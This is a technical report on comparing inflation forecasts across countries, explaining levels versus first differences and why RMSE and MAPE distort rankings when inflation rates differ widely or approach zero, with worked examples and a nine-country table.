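# Comparing inflation forecasts across countries: relative error measures and the choice between levels and first differences

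## Inflation series, forecasts and forecast errors

Inflation is the rate at which the general level of consumer prices rises. Central banks consider where inflation is heading when they set interest rates, so economists have built many models to forecast it, from one-line rules to large systems of equations. They compare the models by checking the forecasts against actual inflation. This is harder for several countries than for one, because inflation rates differ so much. Swiss consumer prices were 1.4 percent higher in November 2026 than a year before, according to the Swiss Federal Statistical Office's *Swiss Consumer Price Index in November 2026* (2026). Turkish inflation that month was 30.08 percent, according to Xinhua's *Türkiye's annual inflation ticks up to 30.08 pct in Nov* (2026). The Turkish central bank also raised its inflation forecast for the end of 2026 that month from 28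 to 29.5 percent, a revision larger than the entire Swiss inflation rate. Anyone who averages forecast errors over both countries has to decide how much a Turkish percentage point should count relative to a Swiss one.

### From the price index to inflation and its change

Statistical offices track prices with an index, which gives the cost of a basket of goods and services relative to a base period. The Swiss index stood at 101.4 in November 2026 (December 2025 = 100). The American index stood at 337.511 in October (1982–84 = 100), according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index News Release* (2026). Comparing these levels is pointless, and so is comparing changes in index points. If one index rises from 112.5 to 121.5 and another from 225 to 243, the second gains twice as many points, but both rise by 8 percent.

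Inflation is a percentage change in the index, but it can be measured in several ways. In what follows, Pₜ is the index in month t. The examples below use US index values from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Calculating percent changes*: 277.948 for November 2021, 278.802 for December 2021 and 296.797 for December 2022.

| Inflation rate | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Month on month | 100 × (Pₜ / Pₜ₋₁ − 1) | November to December 2021: 0.31 percent |
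| Year on year | 100 × (Pₜ / Pₜ₋₁₂ − 1) | December 2021 to December 2022: 6.45 percent |
| Annualised monthly | 100 × [(Pₜ / Pₜ₋₁)¹² − 1] | twelve months like December 2021: 3.75 percent |
| Logarithmic, year on year | 100 × (ln Pₜ − ln Pₜ₋₁₂) | December 2021 to December 2022: 6.25 percent |

With quarterly data the annualised rate uses the fourth power in place of the twelfth.

Monthly rates compound, so they do not add up to the yearly rate. Twelve months of 1 percent inflation, for example, make 12.68 percent over the year. Logarithmic rates do add up exactly, which is much of their appeal to modellers. They are also lower than ordinary rates, and the gap widens as inflation rises. It is 0.2 points in the American example but 3.8 points for Türkiye in November 2026, where 30.08 percent becomes 26.3. Switching to logarithms therefore reduces inflation figures and forecast errors more for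 high-inflation countries than for others.

The first difference of inflation is the rate in one period minus the rate in the period before. Swiss year-on-year inflation ran at 0.8, 1.0, 1.5 and 1.4 percent from August to November 2026, according to trend.at's *Schweizer Inflation sinkt auf 1,4 Prozent* (2026), so its first differences were 0.2, 0.5 and −0.1 percentage points. Inflation measures how fast prices are rising, and its first difference measures how much that pace has changed. Forecasters who work with the inflation rate itself say that they work "in levels". In this report, "levels" always refers to the inflation rate, not the price level.

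The first difference of inflation can even have a different sign depending on whether the rate is year-on-year or month-on-month. In Türkiye the year-on-year rate rose from 29.77 percent in October 2026 to 30.08 in November, a first difference of 0.31 points, while the month-on-month rate fell from 2.58 to 1.11 percent, a first difference of −1.47 (Hürriyet Daily News, *Türkiye’s annual inflation at 30.08 percent*). Annualised, the monthly rates fall from 35.8 to 14.2 percent. The signs can differ because the change in the year-on-year rate equals this month's monthly rate minus the monthly rate of the same month a year ago, an identity that Pincheira and Medel (2015) use in logarithmic form in *Forecasting Inflation with a Simple and Accurate Benchmark*. The Turkish figures imply that prices rose by about 0.87 percent in November 2025, so the year-on-year rate rose slightly when November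 2026, at 1.11 percent, replaced that month in the twelve-month window.

Year-on-year rates for consecutive months share eleven of their twelve monthly changes, which is enough to make the series smooth. Monthly rates are more volatile, so an average error for one kind of rate is not comparable with an average error for the other, even in the same country.

Seasonal adjustment and missing data also matter. Seasonal adjustment removes price movements that recur at the same time each year. American prices rose by 0.4 percent in October 2026 with the adjustment and by 0.2 percent without it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics collected no survey data in October 2025 because its funding had lapsed. Without that month's index, the year-on-year rates for October 2025 and October 2026 cannot be calculated, nor can the four first differences that depend on them.

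### Forecasts, horizons and errors

The forecast origin is the last period whose data the forecaster may use. The horizon, h, is the number of periods from the origin to the period being forecast. The forecaster estimates the model on the training sample, and an out-of-sample test compares the model's forecasts with later data not used in the estimation.

Duncan and Martínez-García (2018), in *New Perspectives on Forecasting Inflation in Emerging Market Economies*, trained their models on quarterly inflation for 14 countries from the second quarter of 1980 to the second quarter of 2000. They then forecast 1, 4, 8 and 12 quarters ahead, re-estimating the models each time they moved the forecast origin forward. At the one-quarter horizon, the forecasts run from the third quarter of 2000 to the end of 2016, which makes 66 per country and model. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast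 Evaluation for Data Scientists*, call this procedure a rolling origin. A fixed origin yields only one forecast per horizon for each series, so a single lucky or unlucky quarter can decide the result.

Hewamalage and colleagues also warn about leakage, in which information from the test period gets into the training data, for example when someone smooths the whole series before splitting it. Seasonally adjusted inflation probably has a mild form of this problem, since statisticians re-estimate the seasonal pattern every year and revise past figures. An adjusted figure for 2010 taken from today's database depends partly on prices after 2010.

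The forecast error is the actual value minus the forecast, so a positive error means that the forecast was too low. Two averages of the errors e₁ to eₙ are in common use:

MAE = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / n

RMSE = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n]

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the forecast errors. The root mean squared error (RMSE) squares the errors before averaging them, which gives large errors extra weight. Four errors of 2 points each give an MAE and an RMSE of 2. Errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5 points give the same MAE but an RMSE of 2.65. Both measures are in percentage points when the series is an inflation rate. Pincheira and Medel, for instance, report errors of around one percentage point for countries with stable inflation, even two or three years ahead. Pincheira and Medel, like Duncan and Martínez-García, write RMSPE for the RMSE, where the P stands for "prediction"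 rather than "percentage".

Whether an RMSE of one point is good depends on what a forecaster could have achieved with no effort. The usual benchmark is the random walk forecast, also called the naive or no-change forecast, which assumes inflation will stay at its latest value. From the Swiss figure for November 2026, it gives 1.4 percent for December and every month after that. Some studies use the name for a different forecast. Duncan and Martínez-García use a variant by the economists Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian, which averages the last four quarters. If those quarters were 52, 47, 60 and 55 percent, the random walk forecast would be 55 and the variant's 53.5. When a model is said to have "beaten the random walk", it is worth checking which of the two forecasts it beat.

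### Persistence, stationarity and the unit root

The random walk forecast amounts to a bet that inflation has no normal value to return to. The simplest model that allows for one is the first-order autoregressive model, or AR(1):

πₜ − μ = ρ(πₜ₋₁ − μ) + εₜ

Here πₜ is inflation in period t, μ is its long-run mean and εₜ is an unpredictable shock. The coefficient ρ (rho) measures persistence, the fraction of last period's deviation from the mean that remains this period. Applying the equation h times gives the forecast for h periods ahead, μ + ρʰ(πₜ − μ).

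Suppose that mean inflation is 2 percent, current inflation is 6 percent, and the data are monthly. If ρ is 0.5, the AR(1) model forecasts 4 percent for the next month and almost exactly 2 percent for twelve months ahead. If ρ is 0.9, the forecasts are 5.6 percent and 3.1 percent. If ρ is 1, the mean drops out of the equation and the model becomes a random walk, which forecasts 6 percent at every horizon.

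When ρ lies between −1 and 1, the AR(1) series is stationary, meaning that its mean, variance and autocorrelations (the correlations between the series and its own past values) stay the same over time. The series keeps returning to its mean. Hewamalage and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires the whole probability distribution to stay the same, but the weaker one is enough for choosing between levels and differences. When ρ equals 1, the series has a unit root. The effects of shocks then never fade, and the variance grows with every period, as Real Statistics' *Random Walk* shows. The first difference of a random walk is only the latest shock (plus a constant, if the walk drifts). This difference is stationary, which is the reason for differencing a series with a unit root.

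In theory, a stable series is sharply distinct from a random walk. In a million-step simulation in Bytepawn's *White noise into random walks*, a series with ρ at 0.99 kept returning to its mean, and true random-walk behaviour appeared only when ρ was exactly 1. Inflation samples are much shorter, and when ρ is 0.99, half of a shock remains after 69 periods, or more than 17 years of quarterly data. Over a sample of ordinary length, such a series can therefore look very much like a random walk. *Econometrics II* (Sørensen, 2019) explains that the usual result that estimates of ρ are normally distributed in large samples holds for stable series, so deciding whether ρ is 1 requires special tests.

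A series can also be non-stationary without having a unit root. Duncan and Martínez-García note that the average and volatility of inflation fell markedly in most of their countries, and that most of these countries adopted inflation targets over the same period. A one-time shift in the mean caused by a change in policy is a structural break. Shocks may fade quickly both before and after the break, but over the full sample the series can look as if it has a unit root because it does not return to its earlier mean.

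### Estimating in one form, scoring in another

Talk of "forecasting in differences" tends to run together three separate decisions. The first is the form in which the forecaster estimates the model: on the inflation rate or on its change. The second is the form in which the evaluator scores the forecasts, and the third is the error measure, such as the RMSE or the MAE. (Two others, the mean absolute percentage error and the mean absolute scaled error, divide the errors by something before averaging them.)

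Pincheira and Medel wrote all ten models in their proposed family in first differences but scored them by the RMSE of the year-on-year inflation rate, because central banks set their targets for that rate. One of the ten predicts that the next change in inflation will be a fraction ρ of the last change, and when ρ is zero it is the random walk. In the Swiss example, the last change was −0.1 points, so with ρ at 0.4 (a value picked for illustration) the model predicts a change of −0.04 points for December. Adding that to November's 1.4 percent gives a forecast of 1.36 percent. If the December rate then came out at 1.2 percent, the error would be −0.16 points.

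An AR(1) model estimated in levels, with a mean of 1 percent and ρ at 0.9, also gives a December forecast of 1.36 percent (1 + 0.9 × 0.4). An evaluator who sees only the forecasts cannot tell which model was estimated in differences, and does not need to know. The forecasts diverge at longer horizons, where the levels model's forecast returns toward 1 percent and the differenced model's settles near 1.33 percent. Conversely, subtracting November's rate from either December forecast gives a forecast of the change.

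Hewamalage and colleagues make a related complaint about machine learning papers that credit ARIMA models, the standard statistical ones, with a special ability to handle non-stationary series. ARIMA handles non-stationarity only by differencing the data first, and a forecaster can do the same before fitting any other model.

The error measure is not wholly independent of the estimation, though. Fitting a model by minimising squared errors favours a low RMSE, and minimising absolute errors favours a low MAE. Hewamalage and colleagues have seen papers that rank methods by MAE but train only their own method on absolute errors. This gives that method an advantage unrelated to how well it describes the data.

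### Two countries and two models

An invented example shows how much the results depend on the error measure. Periods 1 to 5 are the training sample, in which inflation is 0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3 percent in Country L, which has low inflation, and 40, 52, 47, 60 and 55 percent in Country H, which has high inflation. Models A and B each forecast periods 6 to 8 one step ahead, so the forecaster always knows the previous period's actual rate. The table gives rates in percent and errors in percentage points.

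| Country | Period | Actual | Forecast of A | Error of A | Forecast of B | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| L | 7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| L | 8 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| H | 6 | 50 | 58 | −8 | 56 | −6 |
| H | 7 | 62 | 54 | 8 | 56 | 6 |
| H | 8 | 58 | 66 | −8 | 64 | −6 |

The random walk forecasts for the same periods are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6 percent in L, with errors of −0.1, 0.4 and −0.7 points. In H the forecasts are 55, 50 and 62 percent, with errors of −5, 12 and −4 points.

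Model A's forecast error is 0.2 percentage points smaller than model B's in every period in L, and B's is 2 percentage points smaller than A's in every period in H. But A's errors in L are at most half the size of B's, whereas B's errors in H are still three quarters the size of A's. Which model is better for an institution that wants to use only one for both countries?

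## Why RMSE misleads when countries' inflation rates differ widely

The institution should choose model B if it goes by average RMSE. In L, the RMSE is 0.14 points for A and 0.34 for B, while in H it is 8 for A and 6 for B. The average is therefore 4.07 for A and 3.17 for B. B has the lower average only because it does better in H. It would still have the lower average if its RMSE in L rose to 2.1 points, even though inflation there always stayed between −0.1 and 0.6 percent.

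### How scale becomes weight

Suppose that someone multiplies every actual value and every forecast in a country by k. Each error then grows k-fold, and so does the RMSE:

√[((ke₁)² + … + (keₙ)²) / n] = k × √[(e₁² + … + eₙ²) / n]

The RMSE is therefore scale-dependent. This does not affect the ranking of models within one country, because all their RMSEs grow by the same factor, but it becomes a problem when an evaluator combines results across countries.

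Evaluators commonly combine countries' errors in one of two ways. They can average the countries' RMSEs, as above, so that a country with errors ten times as large counts ten times as much. Or they can pool the errors from all countries into a single RMSE. Squaring then gives that country a hundred times the weight, or k² times the weight if its errors are k times as large. In the example, the pooled RMSE is 5.66 for A and 4.25 for B. Country L supplies 0.03 percent of A's total squared error and 0.3 percent of B's, so its data barely affect the pooled RMSEs.

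The MAE does not square the errors, but it still depends on their scale. Its averages over the two countries are also 4.07 for A and 3.17 for B.

A country's weight in the cross-country RMSE depends on the size of its forecast errors, and only indirectly on its inflation rate. Adding 40 percentage points to every actual value and every forecast leaves the RMSE unchanged, so a country with steady inflation of 42 percent would have no more influence than one with steady inflation of 2 percent. But high inflation is seldom steady, so high-inflation countries usually have larger errors and dominate the result.

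### Nine countries, one of them Türkiye

A table in *A Diagnostics-First Composite Index for Macro-Financial Resilience to Socioeconomic Challenges* (Gondauri, 2026) shows how much RMSE can mislead. The paper compares three models of annual inflation in nine countries. One is an AR(1) model. Another, FPAS-ARX, is an autoregression with additional explanatory variables, in the style of the Forecasting and Policy Analysis Systems that central banks use. The third, FPAS+ζ, adds a cyclical signal taken from the Riemann zeta function, which comes from number theory. Each RMSE covers five one-year-ahead forecasts, for 2020 to 2024.

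The last four rows of the table below are calculated here from the published RMSEs; Gondauri does not pool the countries. Since every country has five forecasts, the pooled RMSE is the square root of the average of the countries' squared RMSEs. All figures are in percentage points.

| Country | AR(1) | FPAS-ARX | FPAS+ζ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Türkiye | 73.50 | 70.28 | 68.06 |
| Ukraine | 6.50 | 8.99 | 9.22 |
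| Romania | 4.54 | 4.58 | 5.25 |
| Georgia | 4.39 | 4.81 | 5.63 |
| Azerbaijan | 4.29 | 4.35 | 4.09 |
| Russia | 3.88 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| Armenia | 3.55 | 3.20 | 4.51 |
| United States | 3.04 | 3.27 | 3.72 |
| China | 1.65 | 1.16 | 1.79 |
| **Pooled, all nine** | 24.8 | 23.8 | 23.2 |
| **Pooled, without Türkiye** | 4.2 | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| **Pooled, without Türkiye and Ukraine** | 3.74 | 3.72 | 4.33 |
| **Plain average, all nine** | 11.70 | 11.56 | 11.83 |

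FPAS+ζ has the lowest pooled RMSE across all nine countries, and AR(1) has the highest. Excluding Türkiye reverses the ranking of the three models. FPAS+ζ is the least accurate model in seven of the nine countries, but it ranks first overall because it is the most accurate in Türkiye.

Türkiye accounts for about 97 percent of the AR(1) model's total squared error. Cutting the model's RMSE for Türkiye by one point, from 73.5 to 72.5, would lower its pooled RMSE more than perfect forecasts for the other eight countries would. The plain average, which gives Türkiye less weight, ranks the models differently again, with FPAS-ARX first and FPAS+ζ last.

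The table is useful only for illustrating scale, because five forecasts per country are too few to judge a model and the Turkish errors are suspiciously large. Turkish inflation was 58.51 percent in 2024, so a forecast of zero would have been off by 58.51 percentage points that year, which is less than the Turkish RMSE of any of the three models.

Gondauri notes that the Turkish RMSEs are comparatively high and recommends checking the results with other measures, such as MAPE or MASE, or modelling inflation in differences if the series is not stationary. These recommendations address different problems. MAPE and MASE change how much each country's errors count. Modelling in differences might improve the Turkish forecasts, but their errors would still be in percentage points, and Türkiye would still determine the pooled result unless those errors shrank enormously.

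### Leaving out the extreme countries

One possible solution is to drop the country that distorts the comparison. The United Nations' economics department, UN DESA (2026), does this when it averages inflation itself. It leaves Argentina, Sudan and Venezuela out of its global figure because their rates, all above 100 percent, would distort the trend.

Excluding the most volatile country gives the next most volatile one a large influence on the model ranking. Once Türkiye is removed from Gondauri's table, Ukraine accounts for 30 percent of the remaining squared error of AR(1) and 45 percent of that of FPAS-ARX. If Ukraine is removed too, FPAS-ARX moves ahead of AR(1), by 3.72 to 3.74. That is practically a tie, but the evaluator can still influence which model ranks first by choosing how many countries to exclude. Excluding volatile countries also discards information, since forecasts for them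 may be exactly what the user needs.

*Equal Predictive Ability Tests Based on Panel Data* (2020) shows the same difficulty in a much larger sample. It compares the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) inflation forecasts with the no-change forecast from 1991 to 2019, for 35 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and 92 other countries. It leaves out five countries where the gap between the two forecasts' losses was very different from the gap elsewhere. In four of these, inflation rose or fell so sharply that the no-change forecast was very poor in at least one year, so including them would presumably have made the IMF's forecasts look better by comparison.

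Among the countries that remained, the IMF's forecasts had smaller absolute errors on average than assuming no change in the OECD group, but larger ones outside it and in the world as a whole. The global average alone would therefore mislead a reader about the OECD. Scale may not be the whole explanation, since countries outside the OECD also make up nearly three quarters of the sample. A global average cannot separate the effect of scale from that of the number of countries, but results by group do show that the groups differ.

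### Five series out of 1,001

Forecasters learned about this problem from a dispute in the 1980s over the M-competition, a contest between forecasting methods on 1,001 economic and demographic time series. Spyros Makridakis and colleagues published the results in 1982. Arnold Zellner argued in 1986 that a Bayesian method had been the most accurate, since it had the lowest RMSE. Chris Chatfield then reexamined the data and found that five of the series dominated the RMSE rankings. Armstrong and Collopy (1992) recount the episode in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*. *Forecasting and loss functions* (1988) similarly found that the methods that did well on mean squared error did so because of scale effects in a small number of series.

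Until then, experts had favoured the RMSE. In a survey of 145 of them, published in the same year as the competition, both practitioners and academics chose it more often than any other measure for comparing methods across series.

Armstrong and Collopy also tested how stable the rankings were. They drew five groups of 18 annual series from the competition and five groups of about 20 quarterly ones, ranked 11 to 13 forecasting methods within each group, and measured how well the rankings agreed. A rank correlation of 1 means the methods rank in the same order in two groups, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The average correlation for the RMSE was only 0.20, and it was slightly negative for quarterly forecasts eight quarters ahead. The average was 0.70 when they ranked methods by how often each beat the random walk, a measure that ignores the size of the errors. They calculated that ranking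 one-year-ahead forecasts by RMSE would take 170 annual series to be as dependable as ranking them by this count with 18.

Those numbers do not carry over directly to inflation, because the competition mixed company sales with population figures and other data in different units. A series in single dollars gets a million times the weight of the same series in thousands of dollars. Inflation rates all share the same unit. Still, most cross-country studies of inflation use far fewer series than the competition's 1,001 (Duncan and Martínez-García had 14 countries), and the competition showed that having many series does not help if a few of them are extreme.

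Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, includes "do not use Mean Square Error" among his principles for evaluating forecasts, and concedes that it might surprise some readers. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, advise against every measure used in the M-competition and propose the MASE as a replacement.

### Hard countries and bad models

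A high RMSE also does not prove that a model is bad. In the AR(1) equation, even a forecaster who knew μ and ρ exactly could not predict the next shock, εₜ, so the one-period-ahead error would equal the shock. Over many forecasts, the RMSE would approach the standard deviation of the shocks. If that is 5 percentage points in one country and 0.3 in another, the best possible model has an RMSE of about 5 in the first country, while a model with twice the lowest achievable error in the second has an RMSE of only about 0.6.

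Inflation is much harder to forecast in some countries than in others. China's consumer prices rose by 0.7 percent over the year to October 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's CPI up 0.7 pct in October* (2026), so even a forecast of zero would have missed by less than a percentage point. In November 2026, Xinhua reported, Türkiye's central bank raised its inflation forecast for the end of 2027 from 15 to 21 percent. If a central bank with a large research staff can revise its forecast by six percentage points at once, outside forecasters can hardly expect their errors to be as small as they would be for China.

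A country's inflation rate does not reliably indicate how hard its inflation is to forecast. In Gondauri's table, inflation in 2024 was 8.43 percent in Russia and 2.21 percent in Azerbaijan, but the AR(1) model's RMSE was lower for Russia. Inflation can be harder to forecast in a country where it has recently surged and fallen back than in one where it is always fairly high.

An RMSE of 6 in one country and 0.3 in another therefore does not show that a model works better in the second. The same applies to RMSEs from two studies that cover different countries or years. It helps to compare each model with a benchmark on the same forecasts. In the running example, the random walk, which takes no effort to produce, has an RMSE of 0.47 points in L and 7.85 in H. In H, Model A's RMSE of 8 is slightly worse than the random walk's, while B's 6 is a real improvement. In L, B's 0.34 also beats the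 random walk, although it is higher than A's 0.14. Dividing a model's RMSE by the benchmark's gives the relative RMSE, which can be compared across the two countries.

### Where the RMSE is the right measure

These objections to the RMSE do not apply within a single country, and Armstrong and Collopy say that their conclusions may not hold for single series. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) uses the RMSE soundly, with separate tables for the euro area and Switzerland. For the euro area at the shortest horizon, the RMSE is 0.360 points for the no-change forecast, 0.334 for a model that predicts the next change in inflation from the last one, and about 0.43 for each of three more elaborate Bayesian models. All five forecast the same series, so the differences come from the forecasts. The MAE ranks them in the same order.

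The same problem can arise within one country if its inflation rate changes substantially over time. Suppose a model's errors are 6 points in each of 20 quarters of high inflation and 0.5 points in each of the 60 calmer quarters that follow. The first 20 quarters then account for 98 percent of the squared error, so the RMSE barely reflects how the model performs now. For countries that have brought inflation down, it is better to report the RMSE separately for the two periods.

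The RMSE suits a user for whom a percentage point of error costs the same in every country. Take a company that owes inflation-linked payments on equal sums in L and H. At a given exchange rate, each point of unforeseen inflation costs it the same in either country. Model B's errors are 2 points smaller in H and 0.2 points larger in L, so B is the right choice, and a measure that put the two countries on an equal footing would mislead this company. Squaring the errors also makes sense if one large miss would hurt more than several small ones, for example because the company has little cash in reserve. Armstrong and Collopy rate the RMSE above the other five measures they tested for its relationship to decisions, arguing that losses depend on actual amounts and not on percentages.

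The RMSE is also lowest for forecasts of the mean, whereas the MAE is lowest for forecasts of the median. The mean and median differ when the risks are lopsided, as they often are where a currency might collapse. Suppose inflation has a 70 percent chance of being 2 percent and a 30 percent chance of being 12 percent. The median is 2 percent and the mean is 5 percent, even though inflation will never be 5 percent. Over many such cases, always forecasting 5 percent gives an RMSE of 4.6 points, against 5.5 for always forecasting 2 percent. The MAE reverses the ranking, at 4.2 points for the forecast of 5 percent and 3.0 for the forecast of 2 percent. A finance ministry that budgets for the average cost of its inflation-linked debt needs the forecast of 5 percent.

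## Percentage errors (MAPE) and what they do with low or negative inflation

An institution that cares equally about every country, whatever its inflation rate, needs a measure that removes the scale. The best-known one, and one of the checks that Gondauri recommends, expresses each error as a percentage of the actual value. An error of 6 points when inflation is 60 percent then counts the same as an error of 0.2 points when inflation is 2 percent, because both are 10 percent of the actual rate. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) averages these percentages:

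MAPE = (100 / n) × (|e₁| / |π₁| + |e₂| / |π₂| + … + |eₙ| / |πₙ|)

Here πₜ is actual inflation in period t. Multiplying all actual values and forecasts by a constant k doesn't change the MAPE, because the k cancels.

MAPE is most popular in business. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) cites three surveys of businesses and other organisations from 1995 to 2007, in which between 44 and 52 percent of respondents used absolute percentage errors. Gneiting's explanation is that companies mostly forecast demand, sales and costs, which cannot be negative. Inflation, however, can be negative and is often close to zero.

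The running example shows the consequences. All figures except the periods are percentages.

| Country | Period | Actual inflation | Percentage error of A | Percentage error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 6 | 0.2 | 50 | 150 |
| L | 7 | 0.6 | 17 | 50 |
| L | 8 | −0.1 | 200 | 400 |
| H | 6 | 50 | 16 | 12 |
| H | 7 | 62 | 13 | 10 |
| H | 8 | 58 | 14 | 10 |
| **L** | **MAPE** | | **89** | **200** |
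| **H** | **MAPE** | | **14** | **11** |
| **Both** | **Average** | | **52** | **105** |

Model B had the lower average RMSE, but model A's average MAPE is half of B's. The low-inflation country, L, now dominates the average, as the high-inflation country, H, did under RMSE. Even if B's forecasts for H were perfect, its average MAPE would still be 100 percent, compared with 52 percent for A. Period 8 in L, when prices fell by 0.1 percent, accounts for nearly two thirds of each model's total percentage error. Without that period, A would still have the lower average, at 24 percent compared with 55 percent for B, because the other percentage errors in L are also large.

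Real inflation rates give equally lopsided weights. With the November 2026 figures, an error of one percentage point is 71 percent of the actual rate in Switzerland and 3.3 percent in Türkiye, so MAPE weights the Swiss error about 21 times as heavily.

### Inflation at or near zero

MAPE is undefined when inflation is zero, which is common enough when a statistical office publishes rates to one decimal place. Some software skips such periods. *Error measures*, a textbook chapter on demand forecasting, objects that this treats the forecast as irrelevant whenever the actual value is zero. If inflation in L had been zero in period 8, skipping the period would have cut A's MAPE for L from 89 to 33 percent, and even a forecast of 5 percent inflation for that period would not have affected a model's MAPE. Kolassa (2023), in *How We Deal with Zero Actuals Has a Huge Impact*, warns that the treatment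 of zeros affects both the MAPE and the forecast that minimises it, so a published MAPE should come with a note on how the evaluator handled them.

Values near zero do more harm because the software gives no error message. A published rate of −0.1 percent may have been rounded from anything between −0.15 and −0.05. Over that range, B's percentage error for period 8 runs from 300 to 700 percent.

*Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* shows these problems in ordinary data. One of its examples, monthly stock returns for the Walt Disney Corporation, includes both zeros and negative values, as inflation does in a low-inflation country. Several standard measures were infinite or undefined.

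### Why the zero point matters

Armstrong and Collopy say that MAPE is suitable only for data with a meaningful zero. Sales have one, because zero means that the company sold nothing, and 10 units are twice as many as 5. Zero inflation means stable prices, but inflation can also be negative, and there is no obvious reason to give the same forecast error ten times as much weight at 0.2 percent inflation as at 2 percent, as MAPE does.

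MAPE depends heavily on the zero point. Adding one percentage point to every actual value and forecast in L lowers A's MAPE from 89 to 12 percent and B's from 200 to 29, but leaves the RMSE unchanged.

A forecaster can get an even lower MAPE by calculating it on the price index instead of the inflation rate. If the index stands at 100, forecast inflation for the coming year is 5 percent and actual inflation is 2 percent, the index forecast is 105 and the actual value is 102. The error is 2.9 percent on the index but 150 percent on the inflation rate. A forecast of no change in Swiss prices in the year to November 2026 would have missed the index by only 1.4 percent.

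If the forecaster knows the starting value of the index, the percentage error on the index is 100 × |e| / (100 + π). For low-inflation countries the denominator is always close to 100, so the result is practically the MAE in percentage points and has the same problem that MAPE is supposed to solve. In the running example, the average is 2.6 percent for A and 2.1 percent for B, which puts B ahead again. When an "inflation MAPE" is one or two percent, it is usually worth checking whether the evaluator used the index or the inflation rate.

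### The forecast that minimises MAPE

When inflation is positive, a forecast that is too low but not negative has a percentage error of at most 100 percent, while the error of a forecast that is too high has no upper limit. MAPE therefore favors low forecasts.

Suppose inflation is equally likely to be 2 or 8 percent. Forecasting the mean, 5 percent, gives an error of 150 percent if inflation is 2 and 37.5 percent if it is 8, for an expected MAPE of 93.75 percent. Forecasting 2 percent ignores the risk of high inflation, but it gives no error half the time and an error of 75 percent otherwise, for a much lower expected MAPE of 37.5 percent.

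The expected percentage error of a forecast x is the average of |y − x| / y over all possible outcomes y, weighted by their probabilities f(y). This is the same as weighting the absolute errors |y − x| by f(y) / y. Since the median minimises the average absolute error, the MAPE-minimising forecast is the median of the reweighted distribution, as Gneiting shows for strictly positive quantities. In the example, the weights are 0.5 / 2 = 0.25 for the outcome of 2 percent and 0.5 / 8 = 0.0625 for the outcome of 8 percent. Rescaled to add up to one, they are 0.8 and 0.2, so the median is 2 percent. The best forecast under MAPE stays at 2 percent until the probability of 8 percent inflation exceeds 80 percent.

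The forecast that minimises MAPE falls further below the median when inflation is more uncertain relative to its usual rate. *Perspectives on Constrained Forecasting* (2020) derives this forecast for the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the outcome follows a bell curve. It is the mode, or most likely value, which is lower than both the median and the mean. With a median of 10 percent inflation and a standard deviation of 0.5 for the logarithm, the mean is 11.3 percent and the mode is 7.8 percent. If the standard deviation is only 0.1, the mode is 9.9 percent and the bias hardly matters.

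MAPE affects the choice of model even if no forecaster tries to game the score. According to *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy*, it systematically selects methods whose predictions are too low. A model that underestimates inflation in every surge can therefore rank above one that is right on average. Stephan Kolassa, a forecasting researcher, makes the more general point in his commentary *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020).

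This effect becomes extreme when outcomes are close to zero. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset value that averaged about 1 but often came close to zero. A "statistician" knew the process and forecast the true expected value every day, while a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The pessimist's MAPE was about one eighteenth of the statistician's. A forecast of almost exactly zero had an even lower MAPE, 100 percent.

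The same holds for inflation in any country where it could be arbitrarily close to zero. Every forecast other than zero then has an infinite expected MAPE, because the rare outcomes very near zero produce enormous percentages. A forecast of zero always scores 100 percent. In a real sample the average is finite, but MAPE still favours forecasts close to zero. Always forecasting zero in Country L would give a MAPE of 100 percent, half of model B's, even though its RMSE would be higher, at 0.37 points against B's 0.34.

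A forecast of deflation can have the lowest expected MAPE even when deflation probably will not happen. If inflation is equally likely to be −0.5, 1 or 3 percent, a forecast of −0.5 percent has the lowest expected MAPE, 89 percent. A forecast of 1 percent, the median, has an expected MAPE of 122 percent.

### Symmetric MAPE and other repairs

Symmetric MAPE (sMAPE) divides each error by the average of the actual value and the forecast. Despite its name, it is not symmetric, because it penalises a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount. If the actual value is 10, a forecast of 9 has an error of 10.5 percent and a forecast of 11 has an error of 9.5 percent. Goodwin and Lawton (1999) drew attention to this problem in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric MAPE*. When the actual value is zero, every forecast other than zero scores 200 percent. Kolassa (2026) concludes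 in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error* that sMAPE is "either unnecessary or dangerous" and that nobody should use it.

Negative inflation also causes problems for sMAPE. If the denominator uses absolute values, every forecast with the wrong sign scores 200 percent. In period 8, when inflation in L was −0.1 percent, A's forecast of 0.1 and B's of 0.3 get the same score, although B's error is twice as large. Without absolute values, A's forecast and the actual rate add up to zero, so its score is undefined. If their sum were negative, the score would be negative too. Published definitions of sMAPE differ on this point, and *Errors on percentage errors* shows that researchers have claimed limits of −200 and 200 percent for a version that has no limits. In a feature on sMAPE in *Foresight*, the journal of the International Institute of Forecasters, Slawek Smyl proposed a variant for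 data with many zeros, but he designed it for actual values and forecasts that are never negative.

Another fix is to use the median of the percentage errors instead of the mean, so that one extreme percentage cannot decide the result. Armstrong and Collopy recommend this median absolute percentage error (MdAPE) for choosing among methods when many series are available. Yet in their tests, its rankings were less consistent across groups of series than those of MAPE, with an average correlation between groups of 0.40, compared with 0.50 for MAPE. All their series had a meaningful zero, so the tests provide little evidence about how either measure copes with negative inflation.

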